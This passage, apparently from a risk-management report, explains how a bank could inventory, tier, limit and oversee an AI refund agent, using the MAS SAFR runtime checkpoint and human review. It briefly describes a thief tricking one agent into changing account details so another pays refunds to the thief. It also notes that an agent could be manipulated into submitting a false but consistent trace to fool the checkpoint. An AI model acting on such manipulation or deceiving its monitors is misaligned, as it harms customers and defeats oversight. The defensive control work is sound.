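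The bank can also search for agents by what they can do. Software that pays customers or changes records normally needs an account or a digital key, so the bank can list every account that doesn't belong to a person and find out what uses it. This search misses browser extensions that act through an employee's login, which the bank would have to block or detect on staff computers.

### What counts as one agent

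Several agents may share a model or call each other, so the bank needs a rule for counting them. The MAS draft offers three possible units. A model turns input data into outputs such as decisions or recommendations, a system combines one or more models with other components, and a use case is the real-world context in which a firm applies models or systems.

For agents, the use case is usually the best unit to record, because the risk depends on what an agent is for and what it can access or change. Suppose the bank uses the same model for the refund agent and for an agent that summarises meetings. A single entry for the model would not show that only the refund agent can pay out money. Separate entries would show this, and if both name the model and version, the bank can still find both agents when the supplier announces a fault.

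Suppose the bank splits the refund agent's work among three agents: one reads the letter, another looks up the transaction and a third pays. None settles a dispute alone, so one entry for the group is enough, provided it lists the members. If the fraud department also uses the lookup agent, that agent needs its own entry, because a change made for the fraud department could affect refunds.

The bank should rate agents that work together by what they can do in combination. *Agentic Accountability*, a paper on AI agents, sorts individual actions into four tiers by their stakes and reversibility. It uses the term "tier laundering" for low-tier actions that combine into a higher-tier outcome. For example, one agent may be able to update customers' account details, while another pays small refunds to whatever account is on file. A thief who tricks the first agent into entering the thief's account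 details can get the second to send money there, and can repeat this with hundreds of customers.

Rating the two agents separately would probably miss this. Under the MAS draft, firms would periodically review their aggregate risks across all their AI, which would be a good time to look for such combinations.

### Turning "handles disputes" into testable limits

A permitted-use statement sets out what an agent may do, with which data and tools, and for whom. A good statement is specific enough that two people who read the same log would agree on whether the agent broke it. "The agent handles card disputes" is too vague to test, because someone could argue that a $5,000 payment to a stranger's account was part of handling a dispute.

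| Subject | Limit | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Refunds on one dispute add up to no more than $200 without staff approval | Two refunds of $180 on a $360 dispute |
| Counterparty | Refunds go only to the card that paid the merchant | A refund to an account added yesterday |
| Data | The agent reads only the disputing customer's records | A lookup of a neighbour's transactions |
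| Tools | The agent uses only the four tools in its inventory entry | A change to a customer's address |
| Caller | Cases come only from the dispute queue | A refund requested by another agent |

The amount limit applies to the whole dispute, so the agent cannot avoid it by splitting a refund. The counterparty limit would stop the thief who changed the account details, provided the payment system enforces it.

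A single breach of any of these limits proves that something went wrong. The bank also wants the agent to pay only valid claims, but no log shows for certain whether a customer made a purchase, and the agent will sometimes misjudge. The bank can therefore set a permitted error rate for these decisions, such as wrong payments on no more than 1% of disputes, and estimate the actual rate from a sample. It should keep such rates separate from the absolute limits. Otherwise someone could excuse an unapproved $900 refund by pointing out that 99% of the month's refunds were correct.

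### What goes into a risk rating

A risk tier is the class given to an agent's use, which sets how strict its controls and tests must be. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors from the OCC's framework that a bank could consider. Four concern the possible harm: the consequence of the decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its impact on customers and finances, and the sensitivity of the data. The other five concern the system itself:

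- **Autonomy:** how far it acts without a person.
- **Permission scope:** what it can reach and change.
- **Explainability:** whether people can find out why it produced a result.
- **Provenance:** where the model and its data came from.
- **Interdependencies:** which other systems it relies on, and which rely on it.

The OCC suggests that a bank may base its classification on potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" from people to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. This is why it compares a simple agent that can pay with an advanced model that only drafts. For example, nobody can persuade a fifty-line program that pays any invoice with a matching order number to do anything else, but if a fraudster enters a forged order, the program pays the full amount within seconds. A language model that drafts internal memos may make mistakes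 far more often, but a person reads each memo before using it and can delete a bad one.

MAS's draft rates AI on three factors. Impact and reliance overlap with the OCC's consequences and transfer of agency, but the third factor, complexity, would raise the rating of the drafting model. MAS's rating might not cover the invoice program, because the draft does not count tools that follow only predefined rules as AI. A bank that operates in both countries should therefore list every program that can start a payment, whether or not it counts as AI.

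Under the draft, a firm would also rate the materiality of each use both before and after controls, according to Baker McKenzie.

### Scoring the refund agent

The OCC's sample method for sorting uses into tiers is optional, so the imaginary bank has made its own. The bank scores five factors from 1 (least risky) to 3 (most risky), first without controls and then with them.

| Factor | Without controls | With controls | Reason for the score with controls |
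|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 3 | 2 | The limit caps each loss, but an error can still deny customers money they are legally owed |
| Reversibility | 3 | 3 | Staff recover only 30% of the money wrongly paid |
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | Staff approve anything above $200 |
| Permissions | 3 | 2 | The agent can pay only refunds, and only to the card that paid |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | It reads customers' card transactions |
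| **Total** | **14** | **11** | |

Under an additive rule, the bank adds the scores. A total of 5 to 8 puts the agent in the low tier, 9 to 11 in the medium tier and 12 to 15 in the high tier. Under a worst-factor rule, the highest single score determines the tier, so one 3 puts the agent in the high tier.

Without controls, the refund agent is rated high risk under both rules. With controls, it is rated medium under the additive rule but still high under the worst-factor rule, because wrong refunds are hard to recover. If the bank tests high-tier agents every quarter and medium-tier agents once a year, the refund agent with controls gets one test a year under the additive rule and four under the worst-factor rule.

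The worst-factor rule can put an agent in the high tier even when the potential loss is small, such as most of a $200 refund. It would also put an assistant that drafts letters about medical insurance claims in the high tier if it scored 3 for data sensitivity and 1 for everything else. The high tier could soon fill up, leaving testers less time for the agents that can do serious damage. The additive rule gives the same assistant a total of 7 and puts it in the low tier, where its access to medical records might get too little attention.

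The additive result is also fragile because the refund agent is one point short of the high tier. Card transactions can reveal health information, such as a payment to a fertility clinic. If the bank treated them as health data and scored data sensitivity at 3, the total would rise to 12 and the agent would move into the high tier, although nothing about the agent had changed.

A bank can combine the rules by using the total and adding a few minimum tiers. For example, it could require at least the medium tier for any agent that reads medical records and the high tier for any agent that can make large payments nobody can recover.

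The bank should use the rating without controls to decide how hard to test those controls. If it used the lower rating instead, the payment limit would help move the agent into the medium tier. The bank would then test the limit less often, and a broken limit could go unnoticed for months. The rating with controls helps the bank decide whether it can accept the risk that remains.

Tiers can also be too broad. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (2025) calls this under-classification. In its example from the early 2000s, the market and regulators treated all debt with the top AAA rating as low-risk, whether it was ordinary company debt or a slice of a complicated pool of repackaged loans. A bank could make the same mistake by applying the same controls to an agent that issues $200 refunds and an agent that wires millions because both are rated "high" risk.

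### Why adding scores can mislead

Scores from 1 to 3 are ordinal, meaning they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. A consequence score of 2 might stand for a loss of $1,000 and a 3 for a loss of $1 million. When the bank adds scores, it treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 1 to 2 and to one step on any other factor.

The choice of numbers can therefore decide which agent looks riskier. Suppose one agent prepares large, irreversible transfers for a person to approve. It scores 3 for consequence, 3 for reversibility and 1 for each of the other factors, which adds up to 9. A second agent scores 2 on every factor, for a total of 10, and ranks higher. If the bank had numbered its three levels 1, 2 and 5 instead, the first agent would score 13 and rank above the second, which would still score 10, although neither agent's assessment had changed. The worst-factor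 rule avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the levels, but it works only if a 3 is about equally bad on every factor.

Risk matrices, a related tool, have similar problems. A risk matrix is a grid that gives a rating to each combination of likelihood and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

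A risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. For example, a two-by-two matrix might rate a fault low-risk if its probability is below 50% and its loss is below $500,000, medium-risk if one of them is higher, and high-risk if both are. A fault with a 60% chance of costing $150,000 would then be medium-risk, with an expected loss of $90,000, while one with a 40% chance of costing $350,000 would be low-risk, despite its larger expected loss of $140,000.

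In Cox's general version, likely faults cause small losses and unlikely faults cause large ones. If a fault's loss is a fraction *c* of the worst case and its probability is *p* = 0.75 − *c*, its expected loss is *c*(0.75 − *c*). This is always more than 0.125, or $125,000, for faults in the low-risk cell, where *c* is between 0.25 and 0.5, and always less for faults in the medium-risk cells. A bank that dealt with the medium-risk faults first would do worse than one that chose at random. Real losses don't follow this formula exactly, but small payment errors are usually more common than large ones, so the problem is relevant to banks.

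Practitioners who use scores reply that a new agent has no loss history, so a precise dollar estimate would be mostly invented. Scores are quick to produce, and a colleague who disagrees with one can see which factor to dispute. Scores are mainly used to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets, and a reviewer can overrule a result that looks absurd.

This argument supports using scores for a first sort well, but it does little to support ranking agents within a tier, or adding up the scores of fifty agents and reporting the total as the bank's AI risk. It also weakens with time, because after six months the refund agent will have handled 120,000 disputes, and the bank can estimate its losses in dollars from a sample of them.

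### When to rate the agent again

A rating describes an agent as it was on a particular day. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when material changes occur. A material change is a change to an agent, its model, tools, data or purpose large enough to require a new assessment. For the refund agent, the bank should at least consider a new rating after any of these:

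- **A new tool or permission**, such as the ability to change a customer's address.
- **A higher limit**, for example $500 per dispute instead of $200.
- **A new model version or supplier**, or a substantial change to the agent's instructions.
- **New data**, such as recordings of customers' phone calls.
- **A new purpose or group of customers**, such as disputes over business cards.
- **A new connection**, for example if another agent can now send it cases.
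- **Less human review**, for example if staff start to approve larger refunds in batches.
- **Much higher volume**, since an error rate that was tolerable at 20,000 disputes may not be at 100,000.
- **An incident or test result that contradicts a score**, such as the discovery that staff recover 5% of wrong refunds rather than 30%.

A new model version may leave all five of the bank's scores unchanged, because none of them measures how often the agent makes mistakes. The bank should still repeat its tests, since the new version may make errors on letters that the old one processed correctly. If no score has changed, confirming the rating may take only a few minutes. The supplier's contract should require advance notice of changes or let the bank stay on a fixed version.

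Small changes to an agent can add up without triggering a new risk rating. Suppose the bank's policy requires a new rating only when a limit rises by more than 25%. Four increases of 20% would take the refund limit from $200 to about $415 with no new rating. The bank can prevent this by comparing the changed agent with the agent as it was at its last full rating, instead of with the previous version. To do that, it needs a record of every change. According to Linklaters, MindForge's handbook also recommends keeping one so that firms can trace changes and review them properly.

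Some changes happen outside the bank. For example, customers may discover that the agent rarely questions claims below $50 and start to file more of them. Nobody at the bank has altered anything, so no trigger applies, and the bank will notice only if it also reviews its ratings at fixed intervals.

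## Limits on an agent's actions and human review

A $200 limit on what the refund agent may pay per dispute works only if something enforces it. The bank could write the limit into the agent's instructions, but language models do not always follow instructions. If the payment system enforces the limit, it holds regardless of what the model decides. Most controls that act before harm occurs therefore belong outside the model, in the accounts, tools and payment systems that the agent has to use.

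### A separate identity and narrow permissions

Each agent needs its own account and digital key, so that the bank can tell its actions from those of staff and other software. JPMorganChase recommends this in its response to the FSB. The FSB's final report also advises firms to give every agent a unique identifier, according to a Taiwanese news article by 葉 (2026), *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*. If the refund agent shared a key with an agent that summarises meetings, the bank could not block one without blocking the other, and it could not tell from its logs which had paid a refund.

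JPMorganChase notes that an agent may have an independent identity, represent a particular person or act as a privileged part of a system. A refund agent that used a clerk's login would inherit all of the clerk's permissions, perhaps including the power to raise credit limits. If the agent has an independent identity, the bank can grant it permissions one at a time.

The bank should grant an agent as few permissions as it can, which security specialists call least privilege. The FSB's version for agents is "least agency", which 葉 describes as giving an agent only the permissions and access its task requires. For example, the refund agent's lookup tool could accept a dispute number instead of a customer's name and return only the transactions of the customer who filed that dispute, so the agent could not read other customers' records.

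An agent's permissions tend to grow in ordinary use. Suppose staff give the agent access to business-card records for a week to clear a backlog, and nobody remembers to revoke it. The inventory entry lists business cards as a prohibited use, but the agent can still read the records. An expiry date on every temporary permission would prevent this.

The bank also has to deal with agents that its customers send. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol so that banks can check these agents' identity and authority. Without this protocol, a bank may find it hard to tell whether the agent filing a dispute has the cardholder's permission.

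### Limits on amount and rate

A limit on each refund does not limit the total. Suppose the refund agent normally makes 15,000 refunds a month averaging $60, for a total of $900,000, or about $1,250 an hour. If a faulty update at 6 p.m. on a Friday made the agent refund $200 on every dispute, it could pay out about $333,000 by 6 a.m. on Monday without exceeding the limit on any refund.

An hourly cap of $2,500, twice the normal rate, would reduce that to $150,000 if the agent could start paying again each hour. If reaching the cap also suspended the agent until someone had investigated, the bank would pay out no more than $2,500 before the agent stopped.

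Smaller errors can go on for longer. If the agent refunded $2 too much each time because it misread a currency conversion, the bank would lose $30,000 a month, which is more than the $20,000 its wrong refunds would cost without controls. Every refund would be within the limit per dispute, and the hourly total would barely change. To stop this, the bank needs a check that compares each refund with the original charge.

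Caps also stop agents that are working properly. If disputes double after Christmas, a cap set in October will suspend a healthy agent, and customers will wait for money they are owed. Staff may then raise the cap after each false alarm until it no longer protects the bank. A cap that follows the usual seasonal pattern needs fewer exceptions.

### How SAFR checks a refund before payment

A runtime check can combine these limits with a test of the reasons behind an action. In Singapore, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a design for such a check, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), on 3 July 2026. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) counts eight industry members among SAFR's authors, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa.

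Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate what future guidance will contain. A firm can adopt all, part or none of it.

The design puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components: agent identity, a controls repository, a disposition engine and an audit log. Suppose a customer disputes a $140 hotel charge. At the imaginary bank, which supplies its own rules and figures, the refund would go through these steps:

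1. The agent reads the customer's letter, looks up the charge and concludes that the customer cancelled in time. It then fills in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope includes a trace of the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it made. The bank's software rejects an envelope that lacks a dispute number or evidence.
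2. The checkpoint compares the agent with its entry in a register of agents. An unregistered or suspended agent gets no further, and the checkpoint does not look at the refund at all.
3. The checkpoint retrieves the relevant rules from the controls repository. Here they require that refunds on the dispute total no more than $200, that the money goes to the card that paid, and that the refund does not exceed the charge.
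4. The disposition engine tests the proposal against the rules and chooses one of four outcomes, which the table below sets out.
5. The payment system pays $140. The bank has set it to accept only the refund that the checkpoint approved, and only once, so a changed amount or an accidental second request fails.
6. The audit log keeps the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. Nobody can edit earlier entries without leaving a sign of it. The log also covers proposals that the checkpoint denied.

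| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The refund goes ahead | $140 to the card that paid the hotel |
| Observe | The refund goes ahead, and the checkpoint flags it for monitoring | $140 to a customer who has filed three disputes this month |
| Escalate | A person decides | $640 for a cancelled holiday |
| Deny | The refund does not go ahead | $140 to a different card |

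According to Boksic, five factors help determine the outcome: whether anyone can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Judging how unusual an action is requires a record of normal behaviour. The bank would have no such record in the refund agent's first week, so it might escalate far more cases then than it would later.

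Fintech News Singapore explains that a firm can build the envelope into the agent or place a gateway in front of its own systems to intercept the agent's requests. A gateway is easier to add to an agent the firm has bought. But the gateway may receive only a request to pay $140, without the agent's reasoning, so it can enforce the payment limit more easily than it can assess the evidence.

### Where runtime checks fall short

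Some of SAFR's controls are ordinary rules with a definite answer, such as a spending limit. Others check something about the AI itself, such as whether the evidence is good enough, and often give only a probability.

Suppose the bank's evidence check flags 80% of the wrong refunds and 5% of everything else. With 200 wrong refunds among 20,000 disputes, it would flag 160 of them, along with 990 disputes that the agent had handled correctly. Only about one flag in seven would be right, so the bank would do better to send these cases to a person than to deny them automatically, which would mostly take correct decisions away from customers.

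The envelope is also the agent's own account of what it did. If the agent misread the letter, the envelope will repeat the misreading and may still look consistent. Boksic reports that SAFR's paper acknowledges that someone could manipulate an agent into submitting a false but consistent trace. He recommends comparing the envelope with a separate record of the agent's requests. His company sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound because the bank's own transaction system can confirm that the hotel charge exists without relying on the agent.

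A check can also use outdated data. If the refund total for a dispute updates only overnight, two refunds on the same afternoon could each pass a $200 limit even if together they exceed it. The payment system should add each refund to the total as soon as it is approved.

A checkpoint that covers only payments would miss wrong refusals. When the agent refuses a valid claim, no money moves, so no payment rule applies, and the customer may never complain. The bank should treat a refusal as an action and send it through the checkpoint, with a rule that the letter must give a reason the file supports.

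The bank must also decide what happens when the checkpoint fails. *Faramesh (2026)*, a proposed design for controlling agents, uses a check that "fails closed", meaning that a fault in the check blocks the action. Blocking refunds is safer for the bank's money, but about 670 disputes would pile up each day, and the bank would need staff to take over the urgent ones. Letting refunds through unchecked would remove the control when nobody could see what the agent was doing.

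Firms have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and work with clients, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. Those cases show that the design is workable, but a bank would also want to know how many bad actions SAFR stopped and how many good ones it delayed.

Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper* (2026) advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because earlier MAS frameworks began as voluntary texts and came to shape supervision. That prediction is plausible, but MAS has expressly declined to make SAFR an expectation. The stronger reason to adopt SAFR is that a bank needs some way to stop a bad refund before paying it.

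### JPMorganChase's practices compared

On 22 July 2026, less than three weeks after SAFR appeared, JPMorganChase sent the FSB a list of eight practices for governing agents. The practices cover more than the moment of execution.

| JPMorganChase's practice | Closest component of SAFR | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution and traceability | Agent identity, audit log | The log shows that the agent, and not a clerk, paid |
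| Containment | None | The agent runs on a system with no access to the internet |
| Identity, delegated authority and least privilege | Agent identity, controls repository | The agent has its own account and four tools |
| Zero trust and runtime enforcement | Controls repository, disposition engine | The checkpoint tests a refund even if another of the bank's agents asked for it |
| Escalation boundaries | Disposition engine | Staff decide on refunds above $200 |
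| Testing before and during use | None | The bank repeats its tests when the supplier changes the model |
| Circuit breakers and human override | None | A manager can suspend payments |
| Named human accountability | None | The head of card disputes answers for the agent |

Zero trust means that no person, document, tool or other agent counts as safe merely because it is inside the firm. The two texts agree that an action must be authorised before it takes effect. Because JPMorganChase helped to write SAFR, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent texts would be.

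SAFR places a checkpoint before every action within its scope, whereas JPMorganChase suggests firms consider checks at the point of action for agents with more autonomy or risk. For an agent that only searches a library of policies, a full envelope for each search would add considerable overhead while preventing very little harm.

JPMorganChase presents most of the list as things firms "should consider" and calls many of the practices nascent. It also says it is still building its own framework. A large bank has an interest in flexible rules, so its letter is better evidence of what the bank thinks a sensible framework contains than of how well the controls work.

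### Suspension and reversal

If a fault gets through, the bank must be able to stop the agent quickly. JPMorganChase says firms can halt or suspend an agent, constrain it, override it or revoke its access. Constraining it is often enough. For example, if the bank lowers the refund limit to zero, the agent can keep reading letters and preparing cases while staff make the payments.

A suspension can leave work half done. The agent may have told a customer a refund is coming but not paid it, or paid it but not closed the case. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA) that is expressly not guidance, treats completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery. Staff at the imaginary bank would compare the list of payments with the list of closed cases before restarting the agent.

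The agent also has to handle faults in the systems around it. If the payment system responds slowly, the agent might treat the refund as failed and try again. JPMorganChase wants firms to assess whether an agent can avoid such repeated attempts, which can compound an error.

Recovering money is harder than stopping a payment, since the imaginary bank gets back only 30% of what it wrongly pays. It could hold each approved refund for a day before releasing it. If an alarm went off on Saturday afternoon, staff could then cancel any wrong refunds approved since Friday afternoon, but if nobody looked at the alarm until Monday, those refunds would already have been paid. Most customers would hardly notice the extra day on a dispute that has already taken a week.

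### How many cases people can review

The FSB's final report describes two arrangements besides human-in-the-loop approval and human-on-the-loop monitoring, which 葉 lists as AI-in-the-loop and human-in-command. All four use people's limited time.

A reviewer who opens the letter, checks the transactions and records a reason might need six minutes per dispute. Reviewing all 20,000 disputes would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of twelve or thirteen full-time staff. Reviewing only the riskiest 8% would take 160 hours a month, the work of about one.

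The 8% could consist of the 1,150 disputes that the evidence check flags and another 450 in which the refund would exceed $200. Suppose reviewers recognise five out of every eight wrong refunds they see. They would stop 100 of the 160 flagged ones, half of the monthly total. If they reviewed every dispute at the same success rate, they would stop 125. The extra 1,840 hours of work would prevent 25 more wrong refunds, worth $2,500, or less than $1.40 per hour.

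This result depends on how well the evidence check flags wrong refunds. If it flagged cases no better than chance, the riskiest 8% would contain about 16 wrong refunds instead of 160. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of unflagged disputes, because the bank would otherwise never learn what the check misses.

One full-time reviewer would not be enough for 160 hours of work, because disputes do not arrive evenly. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average wait is the review time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With six-minute reviews, the average wait is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and nearly two hours at 95%, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

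A manager who responds to an incident by escalating more cases can also make every review worse, because reviewers may have less time for each case. If the bank escalated 16% of disputes without hiring anyone, the same reviewer would have three minutes for each.

Escalations also need deadlines. Boksic quotes SAFR's criticism that an escalation today is often only "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag". At the imaginary bank, a case nobody has answered by the deadline should go to a second person, because approving it automatically would defeat the purpose of the review and refusing it automatically could deny customers money they are legally owed.

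Watching the agent live is no easier. The agent settles a dispute roughly every two minutes, so one person who needs six minutes to understand a case cannot keep up. A human on the loop has to watch totals and alarms instead, and will catch a sudden tripling of refunds more easily than a single wrong one. Other agents work much faster. 葉 describes a bank, from the FSB's report, whose system monitors more than 80 million transaction signals a day. At one second per signal, people would need over 22,000 hours to review a day's signals.

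### What reviewers miss

The bank could save time by showing reviewers a summary the agent has written. If each summary took a minute to read, 1,600 cases would take only 27 hours a month.

Suppose an agent gives a reviewer this summary: "Customer does not recognise a $320 charge from an online shop. Refund recommended." The full file shows that the customer has bought from the same shop three times and received the goods at home. If the agent never looked up the earlier purchases, its summary cannot mention them. A reviewer who sees only the summary can judge whether the recommendation follows from it, but needs the customer's letter and the transactions themselves to check whether the summary is accurate and complete.

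People tend to follow a machine's advice too readily, even when they have the full evidence. This is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that was usually right but missed six events. Students without the aid noticed 97% of those events, while students with it noticed 59%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

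Experience only partly protects human reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. The least experienced radiologists were right on about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

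Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Only 1% of all 20,000 disputes contain an error, compared with 14% of the flagged ones. If the effect carries over from visual search to reading disputes, reviewing everything would stop fewer than the 125 wrong refunds in the earlier calculation.

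Human reviewers can become less accurate when the agent they review is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI assessed job applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, apparently because they put in less effort.

How a firm presents a case can reduce the bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people on choices about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to make a decision before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. This group followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation, but liked the arrangement less. The imaginary bank could hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision.

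*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information or skills that the agent lacks, such as the ability to phone a hotel.

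None of these experiments involved bank staff reviewing refunds, and the participants in several of them had little at stake, so the size of the effect at a particular bank could be quite different. But the bank can look for signs of it in its own records. JPMorganChase advises firms to review patterns of approval and override for "rubber-stamping". About 10% of the 1,600 cases at the imaginary bank are expected to be wrong, so a reviewer who approves 99% of them must be missing most of the errors.

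### Keeping people for what cannot be undone

British officials and firms have begun to doubt that human approval can remain the main safeguard. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important. For the refund agent, this would mean that the head of card disputes answers for the month's error rate and the controls behind it, and that showing somebody had clicked "approve" on each refund would not be enough.

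In her June speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly said that having a person approve everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic", and suggested that firms may need more sophisticated governance. Banks and insurers had raised the problem with the Bank in late 2025. At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) summarised, several participants wanted risk management to emphasise testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems more.

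Other authorities worry that banks will remove people too quickly. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee work that AI increasingly handles, including repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). These positions conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a bank can oversee a process closely without approving every step, and Breeden objected to a human in the loop for *all* actions.

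The FSB recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported in October. JPMorganChase also keeps human approval as an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions. It would prohibit some actions outright and require a second approver for others.

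A rough calculation supports this approach. The expected saving from a review is *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *r* is the probability that the reviewer notices the error, and *L* is the loss that the bank cannot recover. Suppose a six-minute review costs $4 and *r* is five in eight. The bank recovers 30% of wrong refunds, so *L* is $70 for a typical refund of $100.

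| Action | Probability of error | Loss the bank cannot recover | Expected saving from a $4 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any refund | 1% | $70 | $0.44 |
| A refund that the evidence check flagged | 14% | $70 | About $6 |
| An irreversible transfer of $500,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 | About $310 |

Reviewing the large transfer is expected to save many times what it costs, even though the agent is ten times less likely to be wrong about it and the reviewer is no better at spotting errors. Automation bias is therefore a poor argument for dropping human approval of such actions. Even if the reviewer noticed only one error in ten, the expected saving would be $50.

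The formula counts only the bank's money. Refusing a refund to someone who needs it for rent may cost the bank nothing but seriously harm the customer, so the bank should escalate some refusals that the formula alone would leave to the agent. Reviewers also need time to act on their doubts. A reviewer who has 40 seconds to approve a $500,000 transfer while a manager waits may notice an error and approve the payment anyway.

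## Linking each control to a supervisory expectation

A control map is a table that links risks, control objectives, controls, owners, tests and evidence to supervisory texts. In the refund agent's map, for example, the entry for the payment limit lists the person who runs it, the test that shows whether it works and the expectations it helps to meet. The bank can use the map to answer an examiner's questions about an expectation quickly and to see which questions it can't answer.

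The hard part of linking controls to supervisory expectations is deciding what each link means. If someone just lists the OCC's sixteen components, writes "payment limit" or "human review" beside each and reports that the bank has covered everything, the map is useless.

Cybersecurity specialists have worked on this problem for years. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) links its publications to other standards and laws. They found that many existing maps state only that two items are related, so users still have to read both documents to find out how. Their method should work for any requirement written in ordinary prose, including a bank supervisor's.

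### Building the map

The imaginary bank should first write down who will use the map and why. Its risk officers need to know how much each of the refund agent's controls helps meet each expectation. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct links. Almost every control has something to do with governance, and a map that recorded all such connections would link nearly every control to nearly every expectation.

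The bank can then build the map in five steps:

1. **Break each text into single testable statements.** The MindForge handbook's item on tracing and reviewing changes, as Linklaters summarises it, makes three statements: the bank records every change, it can find out which version of the agent paid a given refund, and a suitable person reviews each change. A bank can easily do the first and neglect the last. Beside each statement, the mapper notes the date of the text and whether it uses "must", "should" or "may".
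2. **Write a control objective for each statement.** "A suitable person reviews each change" could become "the agent handles no live dispute on a model version that the bank has not tested and approved". Statements from several countries can often share an objective.
3. **Attach the control, its owner, a test, the evidence and a frequency.**
4. **Mark how strong the link is, and why.** A written reason gives a colleague something to disagree with.
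5. **List the gaps in both directions.** Some expectations will have no control, and some controls will have no expectation.

A mapper can split a text too finely. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a document with 10 high-level items, 100 mid-level ones and 1,000 low-level ones, where mapping all 1,000 could take far more time than is practical. It is sensible to stop splitting once a single test can show whether a statement is true.

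The entries in the third step also have to be consistent with each other. *Control 2.6*, part of a public catalogue of controls for agents built with Microsoft's software, warns that the analytics page of one Microsoft product keeps transcripts for only 28 days. A bank that tested such an agent every quarter and relied on that page for evidence would be missing about two of the three months of transcripts.

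Scarfone and colleagues recommend mapping a representative sample first and asking other experts to review it. At the bank, two people could map the same ten statements separately. If they disagree on four, they should settle what the link types mean before they map several hundred more.

### What "covers" can mean

Scarfone and colleagues describe five possible relationships between two items, borrowed from set theory. Suppose a supervisor expected a person to approve every refund above $200. The bank's control objective could relate to that expectation in any of these ways:

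| Relationship to the expectation | The bank's objective | What the bank leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A person approves every refund above $200 | Nothing |
| Superset | A person approves every refund above $100 | Nothing |
| Subset | A person approves every refund above $500 | Refunds between $200 and $500 |
| Intersects | A person approves every refund for an online purchase | Refunds above $200 for purchases in shops |
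| None | The bank keeps the agent's log for six months | Everything |

A mapper could write "covers" in every row except the last, but only an equal or superset objective meets the whole expectation. The imaginary bank has about 450 disputes a month in which the refund would exceed $200. If 150 of those refunds exceed $500, the subset objective leaves 300 large refunds a month that nobody approves, and a reader who saw only "covers" would not know about them.

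The mapper also has to record whether the comparison is based on the two items' wording, their meaning or their function, which is what happens when someone carries them out. Scarfone and colleagues compare items on identities and credentials from two NIST frameworks, one of which refers to authorised "users" and the other to authorised "individuals". The items only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. For a bank's controls, function is usually the best basis, because two texts can use the same words and have different effects on customers' money.

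NIST has a separate set of relationships for linking different kinds of things, such as a control and a requirement. A control "supports" a requirement if it helps to achieve it, and the mapper can also record whether the control is one example of how to achieve the requirement, an integral part of it, or something that must come first. This record helps when a bank wants to remove a control. For example, the bank can replace staff approval with another control if approval is only one way to meet an expectation, but not if approval is integral to it.

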